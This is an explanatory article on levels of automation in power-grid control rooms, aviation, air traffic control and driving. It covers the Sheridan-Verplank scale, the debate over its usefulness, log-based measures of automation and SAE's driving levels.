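# Levels of Automation and Delegated Control in Transport, Aviation and Power Grids

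## What is being graded, and how is a power grid controlled?

A level of automation is a grade for how a human and a machine divide a task. Standards bodies and regulators for cars, trains, aircraft and ships have drawn up scales of these grades, most of which run from a human doing everything to a machine that needs nobody present. The scales matter for safety because people have to know which parts of the job are theirs, particularly when the machine stops doing its part. Electricity grids raise the same problem, but they are unusual in that some of their equipment has acted without human approval for generations, while much of the newest software, including AI tools, only gives advice.

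The grade describes only how work is divided between the human and the machine. A protection relay, which disconnects a power line when it detects a short circuit, follows a fixed rule and acts entirely on its own. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) presents a far more sophisticated machine, a language-model assistant for grid control rooms that leaves authority with the human operator. The relay would rank higher on a scale of automation, though it isn't more capable, and the grade alone doesn't show which of the two is safer.

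### Automation, delegation and autonomy

Automation means that a machine carries out a function a person would otherwise perform. In supervisory control, a person sets the targets and limits, the machine adjusts continuously, and the person watches and intervenes when something looks wrong. The G-PST Consortium's *Vision for the Control Room of the Future*, which the Electric Power Research Institute wrote with input from six grid operators, describes future control-room staff in this role, supervising automated systems and stepping in during emergencies or to override a malfunction.

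Delegating means giving a machine authority to take stated actions under stated conditions without approval of each one. If a control-room operator sets a target voltage and a controller adjusts a transformer to hold it, the operator has delegated the transformer adjustments. The controller would need separate authority to disconnect a customer for the same purpose, and the operator may well want to withhold it.

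"Autonomous" can mean that a machine acts unattended or that it chooses its own goals, and the literature on power grids uses the word in several ways. In *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*, Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022) write that software can execute simple processes "autonomously", meaning that nobody has to attend. They also write that local control in small energy communities is becoming "more autonomous", meaning that the community, rather than a distant company, decides how to use its energy. A frequency controller is autonomous only in the sense that it acts unattended. It can run for years without intervention, but engineers set its target. Scales of automation grade unattended action, so a high level on one of them doesn't imply that a machine sets its own objectives.

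### What has to stay within limits

The system operator is the organisation that runs a grid in real time. A transmission system operator runs the high-voltage network that carries bulk power across a region or country, and distribution system operators run the lower-voltage networks that reach homes and businesses. "Control-room operator" means the person on shift.

Wires store almost no electricity, so generation has to match consumption from one second to the next. Any mismatch changes the grid's frequency. The large generators on an alternating-current grid all turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When consumption exceeds generation, the spinning machines supply the missing energy and slow down, so the frequency falls across the whole interconnected grid at once. The energy stored in these rotating masses gives the grid its inertia,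 and the frequency falls more slowly when there is more of it.

Power lines have thermal limits. Current heats a conductor, making it stretch and sag towards whatever is underneath. Heating takes time, so a line can often carry a moderate overload for some minutes, and that delay is a large part of why humans can still manage overloads. Voltage also has to stay within a band and, unlike frequency, it varies from place to place. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's rulebook for running transmission systems, sets the band in Continental Europe at 90 to 105 per cent of the reference value for the highest-voltage lines, or 360 to 420 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt network.

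These limits have to hold after a failure as well as before it. Under the rule of N-1 security, the grid must survive the loss of any single element, such as one line or one generator. For example, if two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts and each is carrying 600, neither is overloaded. But if one trips, its flow moves to the other, which then carries 1,200. To satisfy N-1, the system operator has to hold the total to 1,000 megawatts, half the lines' combined capacity.

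The European Commission defines the normal state of a grid as one that stays within limits after any failure on a prepared list, "taking into account the effect of the available remedial actions". A remedial action is any step the system operator takes to bring the grid back within limits, such as switching lines or telling one power station to produce less and another more. Suppose the surviving line in the example can stand 1,200 megawatts for ten minutes. If a remedial action can reliably remove 200 megawatts within those ten minutes, the system operator may let the full 1,200 flow before any failure. The extra 200 megawatts of everyday capacity then depend on a person or an automatic system acting in time.

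### The control room and its tools

Until the 1970s, the centrepiece of a control room was a wall-sized map of the network with bulbs and meters on it. *Control Room of the Future Research Roadmap* (Kelly, McGuinness and colleagues, 2021) describes how computer displays then replaced the map, and notes that the rooms of 2021 still look like those of 1980. Computer displays came with SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Equipment in each substation measures flows, voltages and switch positions and sends the readings to the control centre, and commands to open or close a switch travel back the same way.

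An energy management system turns this telemetry into information a person can use. It first performs state estimation, which fits the imperfect measurements to a model of the network to get one consistent picture. It then performs contingency analysis, which removes one element at a time from the model, recalculates the flows and reports which losses would break a limit. European rules require this at least every 15 minutes. The G-PST Consortium lists more than a dozen other kinds of analysis that control rooms may run, including calculations of inertia and of how close the voltage is to collapse.

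People still make most of the decisions that follow. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) calls control-centre operators the backbone of today's grid operation. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a thesis on Nordic control rooms, describes the usual posts. Balancing engineers watch the frequency, switching engineers reconfigure the network for maintenance or after a fault, power system analysts track how much power the lines can safely transfer, and an engineer on duty oversees the shift. According to Marot and colleagues, operators in most control centres still switch equipment by hand, study planned outages themselves and take over in emergencies.

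### Who acts, and how fast

How much of this a person can do depends mostly on the time available. The table gives typical figures. The frequency figures come from the European Commission and apply to Continental Europe.

| Time scale | What acts | Typical figures | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protection relays and circuit breakers | Disconnect a short circuit in roughly a tenth of a second | Engineers choose the settings in advance |
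| Seconds | Fast reserves that respond to local frequency | Half of full output within 15 seconds, all of it within 30, after a large deviation | None during the response |
| Seconds to minutes | Automatic balancing by a central controller | Frequency back to its target within 15 minutes, with manual help if necessary | Control room supervises |
| Minutes to hours | Manual reserves, switching, changes to power-station schedules | Fresh contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes | Control-room operators decide |

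Protection has to be automatic. Every grid becomes unstable if a fault lasts too long, and the limit is often a fraction of a second, which is too short for a person to notice an alarm and reach a switch.

Suppose a 1,000-megawatt power station in Continental Europe fails. The fast reserves there have to cover a sudden loss of at least 3,000 megawatts, and they reach full output when the frequency is 200 millihertz (0.2 hertz) off target. That is 15 megawatts per millihertz, so a loss of 1,000 megawatts leaves the frequency about 67 millihertz low. In practice the gap is somewhat smaller, because many motors draw less power as they slow down. The frequency has stopped falling but is still outside its standard range of 50 millihertz either side of the target. Automatic balancing now raises output elsewhere to bring the frequency back and free the fast reserves for the next failure. If that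 isn't enough, control-room operators can call on manual reserves.

The two kinds of balancing illustrate the difference between closed loop and open loop. In closed loop, the machine acts directly on the equipment. The automatic controller takes the measured error as its input and sends new targets straight to power stations. In open loop, the machine recommends and a human acts. (Control engineers also use "open loop" in a different sense, for a controller that never measures the result of its action.) A function can move from one arrangement to the other without any change in the physics. Nordic system operators used to activate one class of reserve mainly by telephone, and Svensson describes how software is replacing those calls.

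Marot and colleagues suggest that a control room might omit the operator's confirmation where the response has to be fast, possibly in some emergencies, or where an automated process keeps producing the expected result. A need for speed can make confirmation impossible, but a good record comes mostly from ordinary days, so it is weak evidence of how the process will perform in conditions in which it has rarely operated.

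### Operating states

Control rooms also need a shared way to describe how much trouble the grid is in. The European Commission defines five states. In the normal state, the grid is within its limits and would stay there after any listed failure, with remedial actions if necessary. In the alert state, the grid is still within its limits, but at least one listed failure would cause a violation that the available actions couldn't fix, or reserves have been more than 20 per cent short for over half an hour, or the frequency has stayed off target too long. The 67-millihertz deviation in the example would trigger an alert if it lasted more than 15 minutes.

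The emergency state begins when the grid breaks a limit or when the system operator activates its defence plan, a set of last-resort measures. It also begins if essential control-room tools fail for longer than 30 minutes, even if every line and generator is working normally. The blackout state begins when a system operator has lost more than half the demand in its area, or when the area has had no voltage at all for at least three minutes. The restoration state begins when the system operator starts carrying out its plan to bring the system back.

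### Why system operators want more automation

One reason is that wind and solar output varies with the weather. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* adds that inertia is falling. Most wind turbines and solar panels connect through power electronics and don't contribute the heavy spinning mass of a conventional power station, so the grid's frequency changes faster after a failure, leaving less time to respond.

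Distribution system operators have historically been fairly passive, as *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes, because power flowed one way, from large stations to customers. Rooftop solar panels, batteries and electric cars now send power in both directions, so operators have to manage voltage and flows actively. The number of devices also matters, because a control room could not direct a hundred thousand batteries by telephone.

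The G-PST Consortium observes that transmission networks have stayed relatively static while generation and demand have shifted, so system operators run them closer to their security limits. New lines are expensive and unpopular, so Marot and colleagues conclude that operators will have to get more out of the existing grid. They expect the job to change as it did for airline pilots, who now plan a route and leave most of the steering to an autopilot.

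Workload is the reason people in the field cite most readily, but the evidence for it is thinner than its popularity suggests. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) cites expert operators' growing workload as a reason to build an AI assistant for grid studies, but the paper is about the assistant rather than the workload. For *An Analysis of Grid Operator Survey Responses*, Fallon, Jefferson and Andersen (2022) asked 20 control-room operators about their vulnerabilities during a shift. The most common were inexperience, high mental workload and fatigue. The survey shows a heavy workload at one point in time, so it can't show whether workload has risen.

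Svensson asked about change in a questionnaire completed by 15 control-room staff at Nordic system operators. Most said the grid had become less predictable, and one balancing engineer called the work "more stressful". The switching engineers, however, reported no change in their tasks, and some analysts and engineers on duty said that monitoring security limits had become easier with better tools. So operators do report a rising workload, but the samples are small and the reports seem to be strongest in balancing. One clear cause in balancing is that Nordic markets have been moving from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods, which gives staff four periods to manage each hour instead of one.

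Some of the operators' workload comes from the technology itself. Marot and colleagues report that when system operators upgrade protection and control equipment, the new devices typically send far more alarms to the control centre, swamping operators with superfluous information. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) write in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that a main aim of new automation is to lower mental demand, but that operations staff have traditionally hesitated to accept it. Four in five of Svensson's respondents expected more highly automated tools to make their work more efficient, and three in five were dissatisfied with the tools they already had.

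## What do the general levels-of-automation scales measure?

The best-known general scale comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person at the surface could control a remote vehicle with sensors and a mechanical arm. Moving every joint of the arm by hand while watching a murky video picture is slow, and a computer can do parts of the work. For example, an operator might press a button to make the arm unscrew a nut and check the resistance after each turn, then take back control once the nut is free. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe how much of such a job the person has handed over to the computer.

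### The ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the levels their best-known wording, which the table paraphrases.

| Level | What the computer does | What changes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The human does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Who proposes |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Who proposes |
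| 4 | Suggests one option | Who proposes |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the human approves | Who approves, and who acts |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time | How long the human has to object |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Whether the human hears about it |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the human asks | Whether the human hears about it |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own rules call for it | Whether the human hears about it |
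| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | The human has no part |

Up to level 4, the person makes the choice and carries it out, and these levels differ only in how much of the analysis the computer has done beforehand. Level 5 is the first at which the computer operates the equipment itself, but the person must approve each action. Delegation starts at level 6, where the computer acts unless the person objects.

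At level 6, a lot depends on how long the computer waits for the human to object before it acts. Sheridan and Verplank's original wording gave the human plenty of time to stop the action, and the 2000 wording gives a restricted time, but neither specifies how long. A computer that waits ten minutes and one that waits two seconds are therefore both at level 6. But nobody can judge an unfamiliar situation in two seconds, so the second computer is effectively at level 7.

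Above level 6, the scale measures how much the computer reports to the human. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does no more of the task but tells the human less. A designer can therefore raise a system's level of automation by withholding information from the person supervising it, which is hard to regard as an improvement.

So the ten steps measure several different things, one after another. The numbers only rank the levels. Level 8 isn't twice as automated as level 4, and an average of two levels has no clear meaning. The list also omits the operating domain and what takes over when the automation fails.

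### Four stages instead of one

Parasuraman and colleagues' main contribution was to split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and grade each one separately. The ten levels apply mostly to choosing an action. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation*, a research review, reproduces them from the 2000 paper under the heading of decision and action selection.

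Air traffic control shows how the stages can be separated. Suppose two airliners are cruising at 35,000 feet, one heading east and the other north, each covering 8 nautical miles a minute. The eastbound aircraft is 80 miles from the point where their routes cross, and the northbound one is 84 miles away. In just over ten minutes they will pass less than 3 miles apart. The controller typically has to keep them either 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

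An air traffic controller first has to know where the aircraft are. With little automation, pilots report their positions by radio and the controller writes them down. With more automation, radar and transponders supply the positions continuously, and software can highlight some aircraft and hide others that are far from any conflict.

The next stage is to work out what the positions mean. A controller can project the two tracks forward by eye, which takes skill and attention with twenty other aircraft on the screen. Software can do the same for every pair and display a warning with the time and distance of closest approach.

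Then somebody has to choose a solution. The northbound aircraft could descend 1,000 feet, the eastbound one could climb, or either could turn. The ten levels apply to this choice. The controller may think of the answer alone (level 1), pick from a list (levels 2 and 3) or consider a single suggestion (level 4). At the top of the scale, the computer issues the instruction by itself.

The last stage is carrying out the decision. The controller can speak to the pilot, who sets the new altitude by hand, or press a key that sends the instruction digitally. The instruction can also go straight into the aircraft's autopilot.

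Two tools at the same level can fail in different circumstances. Both tools in this example are at level 4, because each suggests one manoeuvre and leaves the controller to act on it. The first scans all the traffic, finds the conflict and displays a suggestion. The second calculates a manoeuvre only after the controller has noticed the conflict and selected the two aircraft. If the controller is distracted, the first tool still displays the conflict, but the second does nothing. If the tracking data are wrong, a controller using the second tool has at least been studying the traffic and may notice the problem.

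Level 1 covers an even wider range of automation when the scale grades only how an action is chosen. It includes a controller who has radar, computed projections and a conflict alarm but no suggested manoeuvres, as well as one who has only a radio and a pencil. Grid control rooms resemble the first controller, with automated contingency analysis and mostly human decisions. They can receive a low grade for decisions even when the two earlier stages, gathering and analysing information, are very heavily automated.

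Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a design method. The designer picks a level for each stage and then considers how it would affect the human's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. If the level is acceptable on those criteria, the designer then considers how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of a wrong action would be. This can lead the designer to choose different levels for different decisions in the same room. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) still use the model, with its ten levels, to describe automation at work.

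### The case against levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, criticizes work on levels of autonomy. The co-chairs of the board's task force wrote that the many military studies on the subject were "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". They also called the studies counterproductive, because they drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. The task force concluded that the armed forces were using too little automation, so its criticism did not come from distrust of the technology.

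The board objected partly because a mission has many functions running at once, each with its own division of work between human and computer, and these divisions change during the mission. An unmanned aircraft might navigate between waypoints unattended while a person examines every camera image. A single level for the whole flight would describe neither activity. The board proposed that designers write down which cognitive functions belong to the human and which to the computer, for each phase of the mission and each layer of command.

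The problem of several functions also arose in airline cockpits. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) quotes a US Federal Aviation Administration working group, which found that several airlines had started with policies that put cockpit automation into a strict hierarchy of levels. After some experience, the airlines dropped the hierarchy and let pilots choose whatever combination of features suited the situation. Two features are enough to show why: an autopilot that steers and an autothrottle that controls engine power. Having both on is more automation than having both off, but there's no sensible way to rank the autopilot alone against the autothrottle alone, so the four combinations don't fit on a single scale. The airlines' change of policy is probably the best practical evidence against single levels, because they had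 adopted the hierarchy willingly and had good reason to make it work.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage a task without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's engineers kept early Mars rovers under close control, although the rovers could have done more alone, because a mistake would have been so expensive. The paper calls this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, where people give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A level of automation records roughly how much freedom a machine has, not whether its abilities justify that freedom, so a well-founded delegation and a reckless one can get the same grade. Self-sufficiency also depends on the surroundings, so a thermostat that works unaided in a home would fail outdoors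 in Antarctica.

Another complaint is that levels make automation look like a simple transfer of work from human to machine. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, point out that operators of a newly automated system take on the extra work of monitoring it. The controller with the first air traffic tool no longer has to search for conflicts, but now has to judge whether a suggested descent takes account of a thunderstorm, or of a request that a pilot made two minutes ago. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) counts negotiation among controllers, dispatchers and pilots as an important human strength, and software can't account for what was said in conversations it has no record of.

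This complaint is a fair criticism of how people often use the levels, but it is less fair to the people who developed the scales. Parasuraman and colleagues state in their abstract that automation changes human activity and doesn't merely replace it. The objection still applies to the notation, which divides up existing tasks but has no place to record the new ones that automation creates.

People often misread Sheridan's levels as steps of increasing difficulty on a development roadmap, according to a Defense Science Board passage that Bradshaw and colleagues reproduce. An organisation that reads them that way will treat level 4 as an unfinished version of level 7. But Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argues in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that as a system gains autonomy and becomes more reliable, its operators become less aware of what is happening and less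 likely to be able to take over. She calls this the automation conundrum. A lower level may therefore be the final design for a function that relies on a person in an emergency.

### Are levels still useful?

In 2018 David Kaber, a human-factors engineer who had helped to develop the levels, reopened the question of whether they should be used in design, though he didn't want to abandon them. Kaber (2019) later summarised the argument in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, writing that researchers need descriptions of how people actually respond to different levels before they can build detailed frameworks for designers. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had given conflicting results, but thought levels were useful and that nobody had anything better.

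Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear plant simulators, replied that a convenient model with poor predictions is a bad guide for safety-critical design. They found that only four of the 18 studies in an influential meta-analysis had used participants other than students, and they doubt that results from short laboratory tasks carry over to licensed operators running a complex plant. They also doubt that more detail would help. A designer can use a separate scale for each stage, then for each function, then let the levels vary with the circumstances. Each addition makes the description more accurate, but eventually every system needs its own description, and the model can no longer be used to make general predictions.

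They also argue that levels leave out some of the questions designers face. When they worked on highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. They found no useful guidance in research on levels. They report a similar experience in oil drilling, where the chief software architect of a production group at Schlumberger asked a 2014 workshop whether anyone found levels useful and got no positive answer. The response at one workshop is weak evidence, but it fits what the airlines found.

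Defending the model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) holds that a simpler or more elaborate version can meet some of Kaber's concerns. In this version, the degree of automation rises when the machine does more within a stage or moves on to a later one. A higher degree of automation is expected to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but worsen performance when the automation fails. This prediction has the advantage of being testable, but Jamieson and Skraaning think predictions of this kind have failed in complex workplaces.

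Endsley's defence depends less on prediction. Her 2018 contribution to the exchange is titled *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*. Her *Situation awareness and the future of automation* sets out the choice as a grid, with functions such as object recognition, guidance and targeting along one side and levels along the other. The levels run from fully manual, through help with carrying out actions, help with decisions and supervisory control, to full autonomy. A designer can use the grid to see that there are more options than manual or automatic, and to compare them before building anything. The grid also avoids the Defense Science Board's main complaint, because it doesn't assign one level to the whole vehicle.

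The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Comparing options requires only a clear description of each one, which levels can provide if the designer states them function by function. Predicting how a control-room crew will perform requires evidence from control-room crews, and there is very little. Even in the laboratory, performance doesn't change steadily with the level of automation. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), having the human and the machine generate options jointly gave worse results than leaving that job to either alone. Kaber also cited the adoption of driving levels by SAE, the engineering body behind the standard for cars, as a sign that levels are useful, though it mostly shows that an industry could agree on a vocabulary.

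### Attempts to measure automation

All the scales so far rely on somebody's judgement of where a system belongs. Wei, Macwan and Wieringa proposed a calculation instead in 1998. List every task, give each one a weight, and find the share of the total weight that the machine handles:

$$\text{degree of automation} = \frac{\sum_i t_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of task $i$, and $t_i$ is 1 if the machine does the task and 0 if a human does. The weights come in three versions, one each for the task's effect on system performance, its physical demand and its mental load.

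The result can depend heavily on which version one uses. Suppose a control room has three tasks: isolating faults, planning how to restore supply, and keeping records. The machine does the first and the last. If the tasks' weights for system performance are 5, 3 and 2, the degree of automation is 7/10, or 0.7. If restoration planning is mentally hard and the weights for mental load are 1, 7 and 2, it's 0.3. Both answers are legitimate, because the machine does most of the work that matters for performance while the human does most of the thinking. In practice, the weights are hard to find. Haass, Warrender and colleagues (2015), in *Toward an objective measure of automation for the electric grid*, searched the later work that cited the method and found no values for any system in service.

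Haass and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories tried to avoid using weights by counting events in the logs of a distribution control room. They interviewed operators and engineers to learn which keywords in the SCADA logs marked machine actions and which marked operator commands. They then divided the number of machine actions by the total number of actions in a sliding ten-minute window. The result is near 1 when machines perform nearly all the logged actions and near 0 when operators do.

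They applied this to 31 days of logs from a utility in the north-eastern United States. The level was high and stable from day 4 to day 9. Then a snowstorm arrived, and the level swung between high and low as automatic devices isolated faults and operators worked to restore supply. They also traced one fault in detail. A recloser (a switch that can disconnect a line and reconnect it by itself) failed, and a breaker upstream opened automatically, so the measured level started at the top of the scale. Over the next two hours or so, operators carried out two remote switching operations. Each registered first as fully manual and then as automated, because the new arrangement of the network triggered computer alarms.

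The number needs caution because an alarm counts as a machine action in the same way as a breaker opening. If one breaker opens, three alarms sound and an operator opens one switch, the level is 4 out of 5, or 0.8, even if the operator's action was the one that mattered. The level also swung widely during the storm, although, as far as the study shows, nobody changed what any device had authority to do when the snow began. The measure therefore tracks how actions are split between operators and machines, not how much control has been delegated. It could well be useful for planning shifts.

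The logs also didn't record how long each action took, so Haass and colleagues assigned five minutes to every one, whether it was a breaker opening in a fraction of a second or an operator's switching step. They couldn't calculate a level for acquiring information or for choosing an action, and their published figures combine whatever the logs did contain. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels mostly grade how an action is chosen, so the count from real control-room data can't be used to confirm or correct a grade on that scale.

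With fuller logs, Haass and colleagues would give each grid function four numbers, one per stage, and treat them as a vector whose direction shows how automation is spread across the stages. A user would also need the vector's length to know the amount of automation, because a function at 0.8 in all four stages has the same direction as one at 0.2 in all four. Haass and colleagues suggest that researchers work with equipment vendors to get the missing information into the logs. Decisions will be hard to log completely. Software can record each recommendation it displays and each command that follows, but an operator who studies the screen and rightly decides to leave everything alone produces no log entry.

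## How do the driving levels divide the task between car and driver?

SAE International, the engineering body, first published its levels of driving automation in 2014, in document J3016. It took most of them from the German Federal Highway Research Institute, which had developed levels for a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation. SAE added one for full automation. Unlike the general scales, SAE's levels take account of the operating domain and of what happens when the machine fails.

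SAE International published the current edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* on 20 September 2026. It keeps levels 0 to 5 but has new short descriptions, with a warning that these are not the definitions. Most of what engineers, critics and lawmakers have written about the levels refers to earlier editions. SAE International produced the latest of those, the 2021 edition, jointly with the International Organization for Standardization.

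### What counts as driving

The dynamic driving task is what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. Under the 2021 definition, it consists of steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. SAE groups watching and responding as "object and event detection and response".

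At every level, people decide whether, when and where to travel. These decisions aren't part of the driving task, so even the user of a level 5 car enters a destination. A fleet company can have software choose its vehicles' routes and even their destinations, but a human dispatcher or the company sets the purposes of those trips. SAE avoids calling cars "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced systems follow algorithms and their users' commands.

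A system counts as driving automation only if it performs part of the driving task continuously. Automatic emergency braking acts only briefly and leaves the driver's job unchanged, so a car with only emergency braking is at level 0. By the same reasoning, a power grid's protection relays would be at level 0, although they rank high on the general scales.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a feature is designed to work, such as slow traffic on a motorway in fair weather with clear lane markings, or a military base in daylight at no more than 25 miles an hour. A brief change in conditions doesn't always take the car outside its domain. If the lane markings fade for a short stretch, a system may manage by following the car ahead and using its map, and alert the person only if the markings stay missing.

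Fallback is the response when the system fails or is about to leave its domain. A person who takes over may keep driving, for example by steering around a crash that the system couldn't handle. When the machine handles the fallback, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. A driverless taxi with a failing sensor might turn on its hazard lights, park on the shoulder and call for help.

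The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a commentary calling the minimal risk condition ambiguous, and the 2021 text gives some grounds for this. A minimal risk condition can be a stop on the shoulder or in the car's current lane, but a car stopped in a fast lane at night isn't at minimal risk in the ordinary sense. The name also depends on what caused the stop. If a working automated system stops the car in its lane, that can be a minimal risk condition. If the vehicle stops there after a person ignores a request to take over, SAE calls it a "failure mitigation strategy" and leaves it outside the levels.

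### Five questions and six levels

A short series of questions gives the level of any driving feature:

1. Does the system continuously steer or control speed? If it does neither, the feature is at level 0.
2. Does it do both at once? If not, it is at level 1.
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding? If not, it is at level 2.
4. Does it provide its own fallback whenever one is needed? If not, it is at level 3.
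5. Is its domain limited? If so, it is at level 4, and otherwise it is at level 5.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must be ready | Limited |
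| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The table simplifies levels 1 and 2 a little. Adaptive cruise control, a typical level 1 feature, detects the car ahead and keeps a distance from it. But it can't recognise everything that matters, so the driver has to watch the whole road and deal with whatever the system misses.

"Unlimited" at level 5 means anywhere a typically skilled human could reasonably drive. The car may still pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, as a sensible driver would. SAE International would also count a car that works only in the United States as level 5, if the restriction is legal or commercial rather than technical.

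The first four questions are about who does what, and the fifth is about where and when. SAE acknowledges that these are independent and says it merged them into one scale for simplicity. As a result, the level is a poor guide to how advanced the technology is. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades because nothing can wander into their path, but a level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology. SAE therefore holds that an accurate description needs both the level and the domain, a pair it calls a usage specification.

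The level also applies to a feature, not to the whole car. One car might have level 1 cruise control, level 2 motorway assistance, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and level 4 parking. Its level at any moment depends on which feature is on. Grading each feature separately avoids part of the Defense Science Board's objection to a single grade for a whole vehicle. However, a buyer who hears of a "level 4 car" may still overestimate what it can do on the motorway.

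### Who owns the fallback?

SAE International's article *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between levels 3 and 4 first among that year's revisions. The two are hard to tell apart in normal operation, because at both levels the system does all the driving and nobody has to supervise it. The difference appears only when something goes wrong or the car reaches the edge of its domain.

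Suppose a person falls asleep in the driver's seat while an automated feature is driving on a motorway that is about to end. At level 4, the person counts as a passenger and is allowed to sleep. The car may sound an alert, but it stops by itself if the person doesn't wake. At level 3, the alert is a request to intervene, and the person must respond. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, but its design relies on somebody being awake to take over.

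SAE calls the user of a level 3 system a fallback-ready user and expects them to be receptive, which is different from monitoring. A person can notice a ringing telephone without watching it. A level 3 user doesn't have to watch the road, but has to notice a request to intervene or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. They aren't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror, because that doesn't affect how the system drives.

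A feature that can usually provide its own fallback is still at level 3 if it sometimes needs a person to take over. For example, two traffic-jam features might each meet 1,000 situations that need a fallback. The first stops safely on the shoulder in 990 of them and needs a person in the other ten, where there is no shoulder. The second needs a person in all 1,000. Both are at level 3. Nobody knows in advance which of the first feature's trips will include the ten difficult cases, so a person has to stay awake and ready on every trip.

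Responsibility for the fallback also affects how quickly a person can take back control. Systems at levels 1 to 3 disengage immediately when the person asks. A level 4 system may delay, for instance until it has left a convoy whose vehicles are too close together for a human driver. Some level 4 vehicles have no driver controls. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator is removing its requirement for a manual brake pedal in such vehicles.

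People can also help from a distance. If a driverless car stops for an object in its lane, a remote assistant can look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. The feature remains at level 4 because the system still does all the driving. If the design relies, even occasionally, on a remote person to take over the driving when the system fails, the feature is at level 3.

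### The manufacturer assigns the level

The manufacturer answers the five questions. SAE International states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level. The level describes what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and what its instructions require of the user.

Poor performance therefore doesn't automatically change the level. A level 5 feature doesn't drop to level 4 when it encounters a road it can't handle. A level 3 user who falls asleep still has the role of fallback-ready user, despite being unable to take over. A prototype can have a level 4 feature even while a test driver supervises every mile, because the level refers to the intended product.

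A test can show how a car behaved in the situations the testers tried, but the claim that it provides its own fallback whenever one is needed covers every situation in the domain. A manufacturer that knows the design and the test results is in a better position to make this claim than an observer in the car. But the manufacturer also has a commercial interest in which level the car is given. It can impress investors by calling a prototype level 4, or leave the driver responsible for supervising a capable product by calling it level 2.

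However, the manufacturer can't choose any level it likes, because the feature still has to fit the definition. If a feature labelled level 4 sometimes relies on a person for its fallback, an outsider can point out that it is really level 3. SAE gives almost exactly this example, but adds that it would be wrong to conclude that the feature is unsafe or "non-compliant". The 2026 edition states that it is not a safety standard.

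### When a level 2 system drives for hours

Suppose a car steers, brakes, accelerates and changes lanes for four hours on a motorway without needing correction, but its manual says the driver must watch the road throughout. The driving feature is at level 2, even though a passenger would probably say the car was driving itself. The feature controls steering and speed, but its manufacturer hasn't designed it to detect and respond to everything that matters, and the driver is supposed to cover the rest.

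Four hours of driving without a problem is weak evidence that the driver isn't needed. If the system misses a serious hazard once every 50,000 kilometres on average, a person who drives 20,000 kilometres a year with it will go an average of two and a half years before the first one. By then the driver will be used to not being needed. This is the automation conundrum that Endsley describes, but with an ordinary motorist instead of a trained operator.

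In October 2025, a Changan Qiyuan A07 using driver assistance on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, China, failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, long enough for a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour to cover about 360 metres. The collision killed a family of three, and official investigators named distraction and over-reliance on the assistance system as the main causes.

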